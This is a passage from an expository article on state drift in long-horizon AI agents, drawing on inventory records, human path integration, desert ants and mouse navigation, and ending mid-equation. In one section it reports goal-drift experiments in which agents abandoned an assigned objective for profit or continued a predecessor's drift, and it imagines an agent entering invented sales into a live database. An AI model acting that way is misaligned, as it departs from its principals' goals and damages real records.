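# Drift in Tracked World State as a Reliability Risk for Long-Horizon AI Agents

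## What it means for an agent to track the state of its world

State drift is a persistent or growing gap, over the steps of a task, between an agent's running account of its surroundings and the facts. It can affect anything that keeps such an account, including a navigator plotting a ship's position, an ant far from its nest, and a language model working through the files of a large program. If an error in the account goes uncorrected, the agent can act sensibly on the account and still make a mistake. The danger tends to rise with the task's horizon, meaning the number of steps or length of work it requires.

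### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns one text into another. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop, gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model makes a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of such rounds.

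The model gets no new information about its environment between tool calls. If someone else deletes a file, the model's input still lists it until the output of a new command shows that it is gone. The input also has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation in Codex passes a set size, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that irreversible choices about what to keep can cause failures, because it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Anthropic's system therefore stores a complete log of events outside the context window, where the agent can retrieve it.

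Suppose such an agent manages the stock of one product, a desk lamp, in a warehouse. It tells workers how many lamps to send out, records deliveries, and orders more when stock runs low. It has no camera, but it can ask a worker to count the lamps on the shelf, which takes the worker away from other jobs.

The world state is the set of facts about the environment that matter to the task at a given moment, which here means mainly the number of lamps on the shelf. The tracked state is the agent's running record of those facts, which it may keep in its context, in notes or in the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). On Monday morning, the shelf holds 100 lamps and the agent's record matches. The agent sends out 30, logs a delivery of 20 and writes down 90. But the delivery contained only 18, so the shelf holds 88. Unless somebody counts the lamps,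 the record will still be two too high next month.

A shelf count is an external fix, meaning an observation that reveals the state without relying on the running account. Looking the number up in the stock database is not an external fix if the agent's own entries produced that number. Shops also make the mistake of checking the record instead of the shelf. *Retailers' dirty little secret*, an article from the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School, describes how Adam Mersereau, who studies retail stock there, phoned a store to ask about a rug. The clerk's computer showed three, and nobody checked the racks. Mersereau drove half an hour to the store and found none.

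### How the account moves forward

At each step the new estimate is the old estimate plus the believed effect of the action, corrected by any observation. In symbols, with r for the agent's record:

r_{t+1} = C( r_t + d(a_t), o_{t+1} )

Here a_t is the action at step t, d(a_t) is the change that the agent believes the action made, o_{t+1} is what it observes afterwards, and C is the correction. If the observation has no bearing on the stock, C leaves the sum unchanged, and the agent is using dead reckoning, as sailors do when they estimate their position by adding up their own movements. If the observation is a reliable count of the whole shelf, C replaces the sum with the count. Most observations call for something in between, with a weight that depends on how much one trusts the account and how much one trusts the observation.

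Retailers' computers use a version of this rule. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, write it as tomorrow's record = today's record + goods received − goods sold. Actual stock follows the same equation, minus unrecorded losses from theft and spoilage. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the error in the record equals the error left after the last correction, plus every misjudged or unseen change since then.

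Kang and Gershwin report a test that shows how fast this happens in practice. A global retailer and one of its suppliers picked the supplier's best-selling product, set its record to match the shelf exactly in dozens of stores, and sent observers to count it every week for eight weeks. By the end, the shelves held less than the records showed, by an average of 5% of the quantity sold. Such gaps become common over longer periods. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong.

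### The belief state

A record that reads "90 lamps" has no room for doubt. A belief state does: it is a probability distribution over possible world states given everything observed so far,

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s given h_t),

where s_t is the true state at step t and h_t is the history of observations and actions. Mersereau's stock system, in the example that UNC Kenan-Flagler gives, might put a 50% chance on five items being on the shelf, 20% on four and 30% on six.

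Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, split the update of a belief state into a prediction and a revision. The agent first works out what its action should have done to each possible state:

b⁻(s′) = Σ_s P(s′ given s and a_t) · b_t(s)

It then multiplies each probability by how well that state explains the new observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

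b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ P(o_{t+1} given s′) · b⁻(s′)

For example, suppose the warehouse agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the lamp shelf is empty. It sends a worker for a lamp, and the worker comes back without one. This always happens if the shelf is empty, but if the shelf is stocked it happens perhaps once in a hundred trips, when the worker looks in the wrong bay. The chance that the shelf is empty therefore rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%, even though nobody has counted the stock.

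There are good reasons to judge a tracked state against this ideal. The belief state keeps everything that matters for the next decision, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* (DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage, 2008) proved that a distribution over stock levels is a sufficient statistic for past sales and deliveries. The standard is also fair. An agent can reason perfectly and still be wrong about a theft that left no trace, so it is judged first on whether the history supports its answer, and only then on whether the answer is true. The belief state also shows when it is worth checking before acting. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a car about to change lanes. Repeated simulations of the move may all go well, but if the belief state is uncertain about the blind spot, the driver should look first.

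Even the ideal is limited by the possibilities the agent allows for. Updating multiplies probabilities, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. If the warehouse agent has ruled out theft entirely, missing lamps will push it towards other explanations, however implausible.

Few language-model agents keep anything like a full belief state. Kumar and colleagues note that several frameworks maintain a single estimate or summary of the situation. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) goes further, training one module to write the belief as text with stated probabilities and another to choose actions from it. Many agents keep only their history, from which the model has to work out the current state again at every step. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a framework in which the model maintains an explicit description of the current world and a checker looks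 for contradictions in it, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, Qwen3.7-Plus completed 63% of tasks from its raw history, 89% with the framework, and 74% with the framework but no checker, so more than half of the gain depended on the checker. GLM-5.3, which already completed 93% from raw history, rose only to 97%. On a benchmark of software fault diagnosis, the framework increased total token use fivefold.

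### Four ways to be wrong

An agent can misjudge the effect of its own action. Suppose it orders 30 lamps to be shipped, but the lamps come in cartons of eight, so the workers send four full cartons, or 32 lamps. The agent subtracts 30 from its record. If the workers always round up, the record overstates the remaining stock by more after every such order. An error in the same direction at every step is a bias, and its total grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the workers instead sometimes sent too many lamps and sometimes too few, the errors would partly cancel, and the total error would grow more slowly, as accumulating noise.

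The world can also change without the agent observing it. Kang and Gershwin note that undetected loss always leaves the inventory record too high, whereas checkout mistakes, mislaid goods and wrong labels can shift it in either direction. A single undetected theft makes the recorded count a stale fact, meaning an item in the tracked state that was once true but has since been changed or superseded. The count stays wrong by the same amount until someone checks the stock. If thefts continue, they bias the record upward and the error grows.

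The effect of misreading an observation depends on whether the observation reports a total or a change. If a worker counts 68 lamps and the agent reads the figure as 86, an error of 18 replaces any earlier error in the agent's account, and the next correct count will remove it. If the agent misreads a delivery note, it adds the wrong number to its account, and the new error is added to any existing ones.

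Finally, the agent may start from a false premise. If it records an opening count of 100 when the shelf holds 90, the record will be ten too high on the first day and still ten too high a year later, provided everything else goes right. The agent can also be wrong about its situation. For example, it might mistake the live stock database for a training copy and enter invented sales to see what happens. This error does not grow over time, but the actions based on it accumulate. It can also be hard to correct, because an angry message from a customer looks like part of the exercise.

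People use the word "drift" loosely for all of these, although it suggests slow growth and fits a false premise badly. Researchers also give it other meanings. Luo and colleagues use it for a pattern in which the agent's picture of the world keeps changing but the agent gets no closer to meeting the requirement it is working on.

### Failures that look similar

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund, gave them a goal such as cutting carbon emissions, and then sent them news and emails that favoured profit. All four models they tested drifted to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found almost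 no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over from a weaker one that had already drifted, several continued its drift. The agents had accurate stock data throughout, so a faulty picture of the market does not explain the result. In the warehouse, goal drift would occur if an agent's record correctly showed a nearly empty shelf, but the agent stopped reordering because it now prioritised saving money.

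In one version of the test, an error about the state of the world shows up in the score as goal drift. The agent had to pursue a temporary goal until the fund passed a certain value, then return to the original one. An agent that fails to notice that the fund has passed that value will keep pursuing the temporary goal.

Retrieval failure is another distinct problem, in which the needed fact sits in a log or a memory store but never reaches the model's context. Better search would fix it. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out this problem by using a benchmark that placed all the relevant evidence in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 36 of 306 questions, and two AI judges agreed that in 16 of those it had used an outdated or incomplete version of a fact it had been given. The sample is small, and human annotators tended to apply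 that label less often than the judges did, but having the right fact in the prompt did not guarantee that the model used it. Fan and colleagues call this failure "state drift", a narrower sense of the term that excludes changes the agent never had a chance to see.

A slip, by contrast, is a wrong action that an agent takes while its record of the world is accurate. Suppose the agent means to order 50 lamps but types 500. If it reads the confirmation and records 500, it has an expensive surplus, but its record is still correct. If it records 50, the slip has become a misjudged effect, and later orders will rely on the wrong number.

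### When an error does harm

The size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it causes. Kang and Gershwin simulated a shop that sells about ten items a day and orders 50 more whenever stock on hand plus stock on order falls to 41. With a correct record, it lost 0.5% of its sales to empty shelves. When items equal to 1% of customer demand disappeared unnoticed and the record went uncorrected for a year, the shop lost 17% of its sales, because the inflated record made each new order late. When items disappeared at a somewhat higher rate, ordering stopped. The shelf was empty, but the record was still above the level that triggers an order, and it stayed there because there were no sales to lower it. A version of the model without randomness gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the damage came from the error always running in the same direction.

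The records most likely to be wrong may not be the ones whose errors do the most harm. *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* compared ways of choosing which items to count at dm, a European drugstore chain. Rules that favoured busy items with large stocks and past errors were better at finding wrong records. Counting items with low recorded stock was better at finding shelves that were empty without the store's knowledge, since a small error in a low count is enough to hide an empty shelf.

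For any agent on a long task, the question is when a small error stays small, grows, or does harm. The cleanest measurements come from navigation, because an observer can compare a traveller's true position with the intended one at every step.

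## People walking without landmarks

A person crossing a dark room keeps some idea of where the door is by sensing each step and turn and adding them up. Researchers call this path integration, and it works like a sailor's dead reckoning.

Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans*, tested this ability in 30 people aged 19 to 26 and 26 people aged 62 to 78. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and earmuffs and held a wooden stick, which an experimenter used to lead them along ten curved, unmarked paths of about 18 metres. On most walks they stopped four times. At each stop they estimated the distance back to the start in metres and centimetres, and turned on the spot to face it. They also walked straight lines of known length so that the researchers could correct for each person's tendency to overstate or understate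 distances.

The headset showed textured ground that flowed past as people walked, and a few landmarks drawn as if they were infinitely far away. Landmarks at that distance shift in view only when the viewer turns, so they gave people their heading but not their position. Nearby landmarks would also have shifted as the viewer walked, letting people work out where they were without adding up their movements.

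Participants' estimated coordinates correlated with the true ones at 0.64 to 0.94, far better than chance. But most people's errors grew along the path, and the older group's errors were larger at every stop.

### Five sources of error

To find out where these errors came from, Stangl and colleagues wrote an equation for the walker's running estimate of position, x̂:

dx̂/dt = αv − βx̂ + b + σξ(t)

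The walker's true velocity is v, and α is the gain applied to it. A gain of 1 is correct, and a walker with a gain of 0.9 registers nine metres for every ten walked. The term −βx̂ is a leak that shrinks the estimate towards the starting point, so the walker gradually forgets the earlier parts of the route. The additive bias b pulls the estimate steadily in one direction. The last term is noise, made up of random errors that average zero but accumulate in the estimate.

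The fifth source, reporting noise, is not in the equation. It arises when the walker turns an internal estimate into a spoken distance and a pointing direction. It adds error to the answer but does not change the estimate itself, so the error does not carry over to the next stop.

The error at the end of a single walk could come from any of these causes, but each produces a different pattern over many walks. A wrong gain stretches or shrinks every displacement by the same factor, whereas a leak weakens the early segments more than the recent ones. Accumulating noise makes position estimates vary more across repeated walks the further people have gone, and an error present at the second stop is still there at the third. Reporting noise is new at each stop, and in the model its size depends on the distance back to the start, not on the length of the path. Curved paths help distinguish the two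 kinds of noise, because someone who has walked 15 metres may be only four metres from the start.

The researchers fitted the full model and several reduced versions to the same walks, and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the data, k is its number of parameters and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better, and the first term penalises extra parameters. A difference well above 10 counts as very strong evidence. Replacing the accumulating noise with noise of constant size raised the BIC by 2,035 for the young group and 1,963 for the old. Removing reporting noise raised it by more than 20,000 in both groups. Tests on walks held out of the fitting also favoured the full model. The evidence for an additive bias was inconclusive because the result depended on the age group and the method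 of comparison.

Stangl and colleagues then tested whether the accumulating noise comes from the brain's store of position (the integrator) or from the movement signals that feed it. Noise from the integrator would keep building up while a person stood still, whereas noise from the movement signals would build up only while the person moved. A model in which noise grows with distance walked explained the data better than one in which it grows with time, by a BIC difference of 194 for the young group and 525 for the old group. This suggests that the noise comes from the movement signals.

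A more direct comparison supports this. On 18 of their 48 walks, participants stopped only at the end. These walks took 35 seconds on average, against 89 seconds for walks of the same length with four stops, yet the final errors were very similar. Keeping track of a position for almost a minute longer added little or no error. Most of the noise therefore seems to come from the input rather than the integrator, although Stangl and colleagues allow for a smaller internal contribution. In *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction*, mice searching in darkness made larger homing errors after searches that were longer in either distance or time. But longer search paths usually take more time, so this correlation cannot separate the effects of distance and time as the comparison between walks did.

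The researchers estimated each source's contribution to the squared error by setting one term at a time to its ideal value and calculating how far the error would fall. Removing the accumulating noise cut it by 50–55%, and correcting the gain cut it by 25–26%. Noise in reporting distance accounted for 14–15%, noise in reporting angle for 12–13%, and the leak and the additive bias for less than 3% each. The figures need not add up to 100%, because the errors interact. Accumulating noise was also the only source that contributed significantly more error in the older group.

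### How fast each error grows

These shares hold for walks of about 18 metres. They would change on longer ones, because the errors grow at different rates.

A bias of b per step adds up to b × n after n steps. For accumulating noise, suppose the errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of s. Their variances add, so the total has a variance of n × s² and a typical size of s × √n. If b is 0.01 step lengths and s is 0.1, the bias and the typical noise error each reach one step length after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the bias reaches 100 step lengths and the typical noise error reaches 10.

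The accumulated bias, bn, equals the accumulated noise, s√n, when n = (s/b)². The bias also becomes visible at roughly that point, because averaging over n steps reduces the noise in the average to s/√n, which equals b at the same n. Someone who checks a walker over ten steps will see only noise, even if the bias will dominate the journey.

These laws suggest that noise dominated in the virtual reality walks partly because the walks were short. Doubling the length of a path while keeping its shape would quadruple the squared error from a wrong gain but only double the squared error from noise. The two contributions would then be about equal, and on still longer paths the wrong gain would contribute more.

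The square-root law also holds only when errors can offset one another, as a centimetre too far offsets a centimetre too short. Errors about discrete facts, such as which of two boxes holds a key, do not average out.

Errors in heading are worse than either, if the walker has no compass. The heading error at step i is then the sum of all the turning errors so far, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εᵢ. While the angles are small, a step of length one carries the walker sideways by about its heading error in radians, so the sideways error after n steps is

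y ≈ nε₁ + (n − 1)ε₂ + … + εₙ

After n steps, the first turning error has affected every step and the last has affected only one. If each error has standard deviation s, in radians, the variances add up to s² × (1² + 2² + … + n²), or about s² × n³/3, so the typical sideways error is s × n^1.5/√3 step lengths. With 1 degree of noise per step, or 0.0175 radians, that is about 10 step lengths after 100 steps. With a compass, each error would affect only its own step, and the typical sideways error would be s × √n, or 0.17 step lengths after 100 steps.

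The n^1.5 law no longer holds once the heading has drifted so far that the walker may be facing backwards. Cheung, Zhang and colleagues (2007) showed in *Animal navigation* that an animal or machine with a compass can get any distance from its starting point, but if it relies on internal signals of turning, its average position over many attempts stays within a fixed distance of the start, even after infinitely many steps. This is because the average forward progress per step shrinks as heading errors accumulate. If the turning errors follow a bell curve, the average progress at step i is e^(−s²i/2), and the sum over all future steps is about 2/s². For 1 degree of noise, that is roughly 6,600 step lengths. A single walker can end up further away, though in no predictable direction.

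Even with a compass, a traveller can lose track of its position if it records that position in the wrong form, as *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain* (Cheung and Vickerstaff, 2010) shows. An animal that stores the location of its nest as "thirty metres behind me and a little to the left" has to rotate the stored direction whenever it turns, and an error in the rotation shifts everything it has recorded so far. If it instead keeps running totals of its distance north and east of the nest, a new error affects only the newest step. In 1,000 simulated journeys of 1,000 steps each, with about 5 degrees of noise in each heading reading, the north-and-east totals stayed very close to the true position throughout. A record that adds new entries can therefore be far more robust than one that reworks the old entries at every update, even when the senses are equally good.

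### Walking in circles

In *Walking straight into circles* (2009), Jan Souman and colleagues asked volunteers to walk straight ahead for several hours through a German forest or the Tunisian Sahara, and recorded their routes by GPS. Science News' *How to walk in circles without really trying* describes the individual walks. The four students who walked in the forest on an overcast day all went in circles, and three of them crossed their own paths without noticing. The two who had sunshine kept almost perfectly straight, except while clouds covered the sun. In the desert, two men who walked by day veered a little but did not circle. A third walked by moonlight, and after clouds hid the moon he made several sharp turns that nearly sent him back the way he had come.

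The samples are small, but the routes changed within a single walk as the sun or moon appeared or disappeared, so differences between people or terrain are a poor explanation.

A long-standing rival explanation was that people circle because they are biased towards one side. *Is “Circling” Behavior in Humans Related to Postural Asymmetry?* recounts that Schaeffer proposed a spiralling mechanism shared by people and amoebas in 1928, and that Lund, who could not reproduce Schaeffer's results, blamed unequal legs in 1930. Souman's team tested the idea of bias by blindfolding 15 people in a large flat field. They often walked in circles less than 20 metres across, but only three veered consistently to one side. Yong (2009) reports in *Do lost people really go round in circles?* that differences in leg strength did not predict which way people turned, and that shoes with soles of different thickness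 had no effect on a walker's path. The volunteer with the strongest tendency to veer to one side when blindfolded tended to veer the other way in the forest.

Souman therefore attributed the circles to accumulating noise. Independent errors at each step are not quite enough to explain them, because walking a circle 20 metres across takes about 90 steps and requires turning an average of 4 degrees per step to the same side. In the Max Planck Society's *Walking in circles* (2009), Souman explains that small sensory errors add up until what feels like straight ahead no longer is. While that feeling is off to the left, the walker keeps turning left, so the accumulated noise temporarily acts like a bias.

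The blindfolded walkers also reached something like the limit that Cheung and colleagues had derived. They walked for 50 minutes, but Yong reports that their average distance from the start levelled off at around 100 metres within a few minutes. When Souman let them lift the blindfold for one minute in every five or ten, they began each new stretch in a straight line. A glimpse resets the walker's heading but does not undo the sideways error already accumulated. Correcting that error requires information about position, which ants and rats get from landmarks.

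Science News quotes the psychologists Roberta Klatzky and John Rieser, whose blindfolded volunteers veered but did not circle over distances of up to 100 metres. This does not necessarily contradict Souman's findings, since his walkers typically began to circle only after about the length of a football field.

### The case for a leak

Before Stangl and colleagues, the leading models of human path integration had blamed a leak or a misjudged speed, not noise. Lappe, Lakshminarasimhan and their colleagues had developed such models from experiments in which people watched simulated movement on a screen. On a straight path with gain α and leak β per step, the estimated distance after d steps is

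(α/β) × (1 − e^(−βd))

With a gain of 1 and a leak of 0.01, the walker registers 9.5 steps after taking 10, 63 after taking 100, and never more than 100.

*Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion* uses the leak to explain two opposite mistakes. People who travel some way and then place a marker at the distance they think they have covered tend to put it too near. People who see a target and then travel to where it was tend to stop too soon, as if they had gone further than they had. The leak reduces the remembered distance travelled in the first task and the remembered distance to the target in the second.

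Stangl and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. First, a model with few terms has to assign every error to one of them, so the leak may have absorbed noise that the earlier models left out. Second, their participants walked, with all the bodily signals that walking provides, whereas the earlier ones only watched. This difference also limits their conclusion, since a leak may be real for people who travel passively. For short paths, the shortfall from a leak is about βd²/2, which starts small but grows faster with distance than the shortfall from a wrong gain, so a leak that is negligible over 18 metres could be serious over several hundred.

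*Overestimation in angular path integration precedes Alzheimer's dementia* still uses a leaky integrator for walked distance. *Path integration in Alzheimer's disease*, a review, reports that distance errors in tasks with a triangular route grow logarithmically with the length of the outbound path, which is some evidence that errors grow more slowly than the square root of distance. A leak would slow the growth of random errors because it erases old errors along with old movements, but the review's finding does not by itself show that a leak is the cause.

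A systematic error also does not prove that its source is systematic. *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?* (2012) notes that unbiased random errors inside an otherwise exact system may produce biased behaviour. When people walk without a compass, for example, their turning errors average zero, but the average walker always gets less far than intended.

### Memory, controls and personal leanings

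*Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions* (Kessler, Frankenstein and Rothkopf, 2024) reports simulations of five experiments in which people walked a triangular route among landmarks. The simulations removed the noise in perception, memory and movement in turn, and decaying memory had the strongest influence on where people ended up. This need not contradict the finding that the store is reliable, because participants in these experiments had to remember the places of landmarks and goals through a wait of 8 to 20 seconds in an invisible environment, while Stangl's participants had to keep track of only one position relative to the start. The contribution of each noise source also varied with the layout, and the contributions did not simply add up, so a breakdown from one task cannot be applied to another.

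A bias can also come from a wrong belief about what one's own actions do. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, participants steered through a virtual environment with a joystick that sometimes controlled their speed and sometimes their acceleration. They didn't adapt fully when the rule changed, despite continuous sensory feedback. A biased estimate of how the controls worked explained their errors well. This is the same kind of mistake as subtracting 30 lamps from the record when the workers have sent 32.

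*Uncovering persistent biases in human path integration* (Scherer, Müller and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the noise account. It re-analysed 11 published studies, treating left-turning and right-turning routes separately, and found that many people lean to one side. Because some leaned left and others right, the average lean was only 1.4 degrees, not significantly different from zero. The researchers then tested 27 people on a desktop version of the triangle task, in two sessions at least three weeks apart. In both sessions, 93% showed a significant lean, and its size in the first session explained 33% of the variation in the second.

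Scherer and colleagues argue that such leanings may also affect straight walking. Their experiment does not test this, because participants steered with a keyboard, but an earlier experiment with blindfolded walkers gives it some support. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, 15 people each tried six times to walk straight, and six of the 15 veered to the same side every time. If left and right were equally likely on each attempt, fewer than one person in thirty would be expected to do that.

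Stangl's experiment could not have settled the matter, because the distant landmarks corrected people's headings as they walked and the model has no term for a tendency to turn left or right. Any tendency that remained would have been counted under another term, most likely the noise, just as the noise may earlier have been counted as leak.

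## Desert ants and rats

The people in Stangl's headsets could always tell which way they were facing, but had to work out their position by adding up their own movements. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* is in much the same situation. It forages alone on the salt pans of Tunisia for insects killed by the heat, and its nest entrance is a small hole in flat, almost featureless ground. A foraging trip can cover more than a kilometre and last more than an hour (Bollig, Freire and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*). After finding food, the ant runs almost straight home instead of retracing its winding path.

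A desert ant keeps a home vector, a running estimate of the distance and direction to its nest. It gets direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance from its own steps. Each stretch of walking changes the vector by its length and direction. For example, after the ant walks 40 metres east and 30 metres north, the vector points 40 metres west and 30 metres south, or 50 metres in a straight line. The ant uses the sky as a compass throughout, so errors in heading do not build up.

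### Stilts and stumps

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether ants measure distance by counting steps. They trained ants to walk ten metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they lengthened some ants' legs with pig-bristle stilts and cut other ants' legs short. They then gave each ant food and released it in a longer, parallel channel. Ants with normal legs searched for the nest about 10.2 metres from the release point, ants on stilts at 15.3 metres, and ants with shortened legs at 5.75 metres. The altered ants had a different stride length on the way home than on the way out, so the same number of steps took them a different distance.

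The researchers put the ants back in the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their altered legs. The ants on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and those with the shortest legs at 10.25. Their strides were still abnormal, but the error was the same in both directions, so it cancelled out. A home vector can therefore work even if it is wrong in metres, as long as a step covers the same distance on the way home as on the way out.

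### Running to a nest that is not there

An ant can also count its steps perfectly and still end up in the wrong place if it is carried somewhere else. Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, trained ants to visit feeders 5, 10 or 20 metres south of their nest. They caught 154 ants at the feeders, carried them in black flasks to a test field about 100 metres away, and released each one with a piece of food. The ants ran the distance and direction that would have taken them home from the feeder, then searched around a spot where there was no nest. They had taken no steps while being carried, so their home vectors had not changed, and their behaviour after release was consistent with those vectors.

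The displacement takes the ant away from any sights or smells around the real nest, so researchers can compare the place where it searches with the "fictive nest", the point where the nest would have been if nobody had moved the ant. Merkle and colleagues located the ant's estimate of the nest's position both by the turn that ended its straight run and by the half-metre square in which it then walked the most.

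| Distance from nest to feeder | Median error at end of straight run | Median error of search centre | Median gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.27 m | 2.00 m | 2.08 m |
| 10 m | 2.45 m | 3.04 m | 3.12 m |
| 20 m | 2.47 m | 4.30 m | 3.78 m |

Quadrupling the distance roughly doubled the error on both measures. This matches the square-root growth expected when random errors accumulate, whereas a constant misjudgement of step length would largely cancel on the way back. But three distances are too few to establish a square-root law. A fixed error of about a metre plus an error proportional to distance would fit the search centres nearly as well.

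Both measures of the ant's estimate are indirect, and they typically differed by two to four metres (last column), about as much as the errors themselves. In the 5-metre group, the point where an ant ended its run was not significantly closer to its own search centre than to the other ants' centres. The trend across groups is much more reliable than the figure for any one ant.

### Searching more widely after longer trips

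An ant that reaches the end of its home vector without finding the nest searches in gradually larger loops, returning to its starting point after each one and setting off in another direction. It therefore searches the most likely spot most thoroughly while covering a growing area. Waldner and Merkle (2018), in *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations*, reproduced these paths with a simulated ant that made slightly more progress on inward steps than on outward ones. Without that difference, the simulated ant circled at a distance and never returned to the middle. Real ants still depend on path integration to find the middle again, so errors continue to accumulate during the search.

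Merkle and colleagues found that, in the first 40 metres of searching, ants from the 10- and 20-metre feeders covered a much larger area than ants from the 5-metre feeder. Ants also allow for error on the way out. In earlier experiments by Wolf and Wehner, which Merkle and colleagues describe, ants heading for a familiar feeder aimed to the downwind side of it and then followed the smell of the food upwind. The length of this upwind approach depended on how long the trip was. Deliberately aiming to one side lets an ant know which way to turn, which it would not know if it aimed straight at the feeder and missed.

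The ant's search is densest at the likeliest spot and wider after longer trips, as one would expect from an animal with a belief state, but the ant may be doing something simpler. Merkle and colleagues think it surely cannot measure the errors of its own compass and step counter. Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf (2020), in *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant*, point out that the width of the search depends on the length of the home vector, not the length of the outward path. An ant that tracked its accumulated error would search more widely after wandering 200 metres and ending up ten metres from the nest than after walking ten metres directly. Pfeffer and colleagues therefore suggest that each species inherits a fixed rule linking vector length to search width. Such a rule could work well on average, but it would make the ant search too narrowly after an unusually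 winding trip.

Their own experiment compared *C. fortis* with the Saharan silver ant, *C. bombycina*, which runs across dunes at up to 86 centimetres per second, often with all six feet off the ground. They expected this gait and the loose sand to make the silver ant's step counter less accurate. They let 166 ants walk ten metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder, moved them to a parallel channel 30 metres long, and recorded the first six turns of each search. Each channel's floor was either dune sand or a hard surface. The two species were equally accurate, with search centres averaging 10.25 metres from the release point. But the variance of a silver ant's turning points was on average about 2.8 times that of *C. fortis* (1.8 to 3.8 times, depending on the floors), which makes its search about 1.7 times as wide.

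The level channels may have been too easy to reveal the errors that silver ants make on steep, rippled dunes, where a wide search would be more useful. A wide search also helps them because soldiers from the colony stand scattered over a few square metres around the nest, and a returning ant that touches one can tell that it is close. Search width depends on the value of the goal as well as on uncertainty, since *C. fortis* searches less widely for a familiar feeding site than for its nest.

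The floors did affect silver ants when the surface changed between the trip out and the trip home. When ants walked out on a hard floor and home on sand, the variance between the search centres of different silver ants was 15.4 square metres, compared with 0.7 for *C. fortis*. When the floor was the same both ways, the two species did not differ significantly. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring distance cancel if they are the same in both directions, and that a change of surface can prevent this. Their explanation matches the stilts experiment.

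### Enemies as a landmark

Encounters with other ants can widen an ant's search, as distance does. Bollig and colleagues let ants run a ten-metre home vector on a test field and then enclosed each one for about a minute, either alone, with four nestmates or with four ants from a foreign colony. They tested 20 ants in each condition. Meeting nestmates made no significant difference, but ants that had met foreigners searched more widely. Bollig and colleagues interpret this as the ants becoming less certain about where the nest is. However, these ants also walked faster throughout the 15-minute search, and across all conditions faster ants searched more widely, so agitation could explain some or all of the effect.

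In a second experiment, ants from two nests spent a day sharing a feeding area ten metres from one of the nests, and often fought there. The next day, the researchers took ants from the nearer nest, let them run their home vectors on the test field, and exposed ten of them to ants from the rival colony. Compared with the searches of ten ants that met no other ants, their searches shifted in the direction that would have led home from the feeding area. The ants seem to have used the encounter as a landmark. This would have helped if they had strayed back to the feeding area, but it misled them here because the researchers had brought the rivals to a different place.

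### Mice in light and darkness

Rats and mice also use path integration, and researchers can record from the brain cells that may perform it. Mice return home more accurately when they can see landmarks. In *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction*, 13 mice learned to leave a home box, find a lever at a random place in a circular arena, press it and return to the box for food. Over 4,453 trials, the median error in the direction of return was 4.3 degrees in the light and 18.2 degrees in darkness, compared with 90 degrees for random headings. The researchers also used a fan to disturb any smells from outside the arena, and found no significant effect on accuracy in darkness.

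Longer searches led to significantly larger errors in darkness but not in the light. This would be expected if the mice kept correcting their estimates by landmarks in the light, but they may also have seen the way home and had little need for an estimate. They also took shorter paths to the lever in the light, so errors had less chance to accumulate. The gap between 4 and 18 degrees therefore does not measure the effect of correction alone.

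### A bump of neural activity

Many researchers believe that the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region connected to the hippocampus, helps carry out path integration. It contains grid cells, each of which fires when the animal is in any of many small patches arranged in a triangular lattice across the floor. One prominent explanation is that grid cells form a continuous attractor network, which can hold a position in memory and update it from velocity signals.

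*Sensory feedback in a bump attractor model of path integration* (Poll, Nguyen and Kilpatrick, 2015) analyses a simple model of how an animal estimates its position on a circular track. The model has a ring of neurons, one for each place on the track. Neurons close together on the ring excite each other and those far apart inhibit each other, so activity gathers into a single bump that sustains itself without any input. The bump's place on the ring represents the animal's estimated position.

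If the connections are the same all the way round the ring, the bump is equally stable everywhere. It stays where it is until something moves it, so the network stores the position. When the animal runs, velocity signals make the connections lopsided and the bump slides round the ring at the animal's speed, so the network adds up velocity over time. These networks are called "attractors" because their activity returns to a bump after a disturbance, and "continuous" because the bump can rest anywhere on the ring.

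Poll and colleagues reduce the whole network to one equation for the bump's position, Δ. In the absence of landmarks, it is

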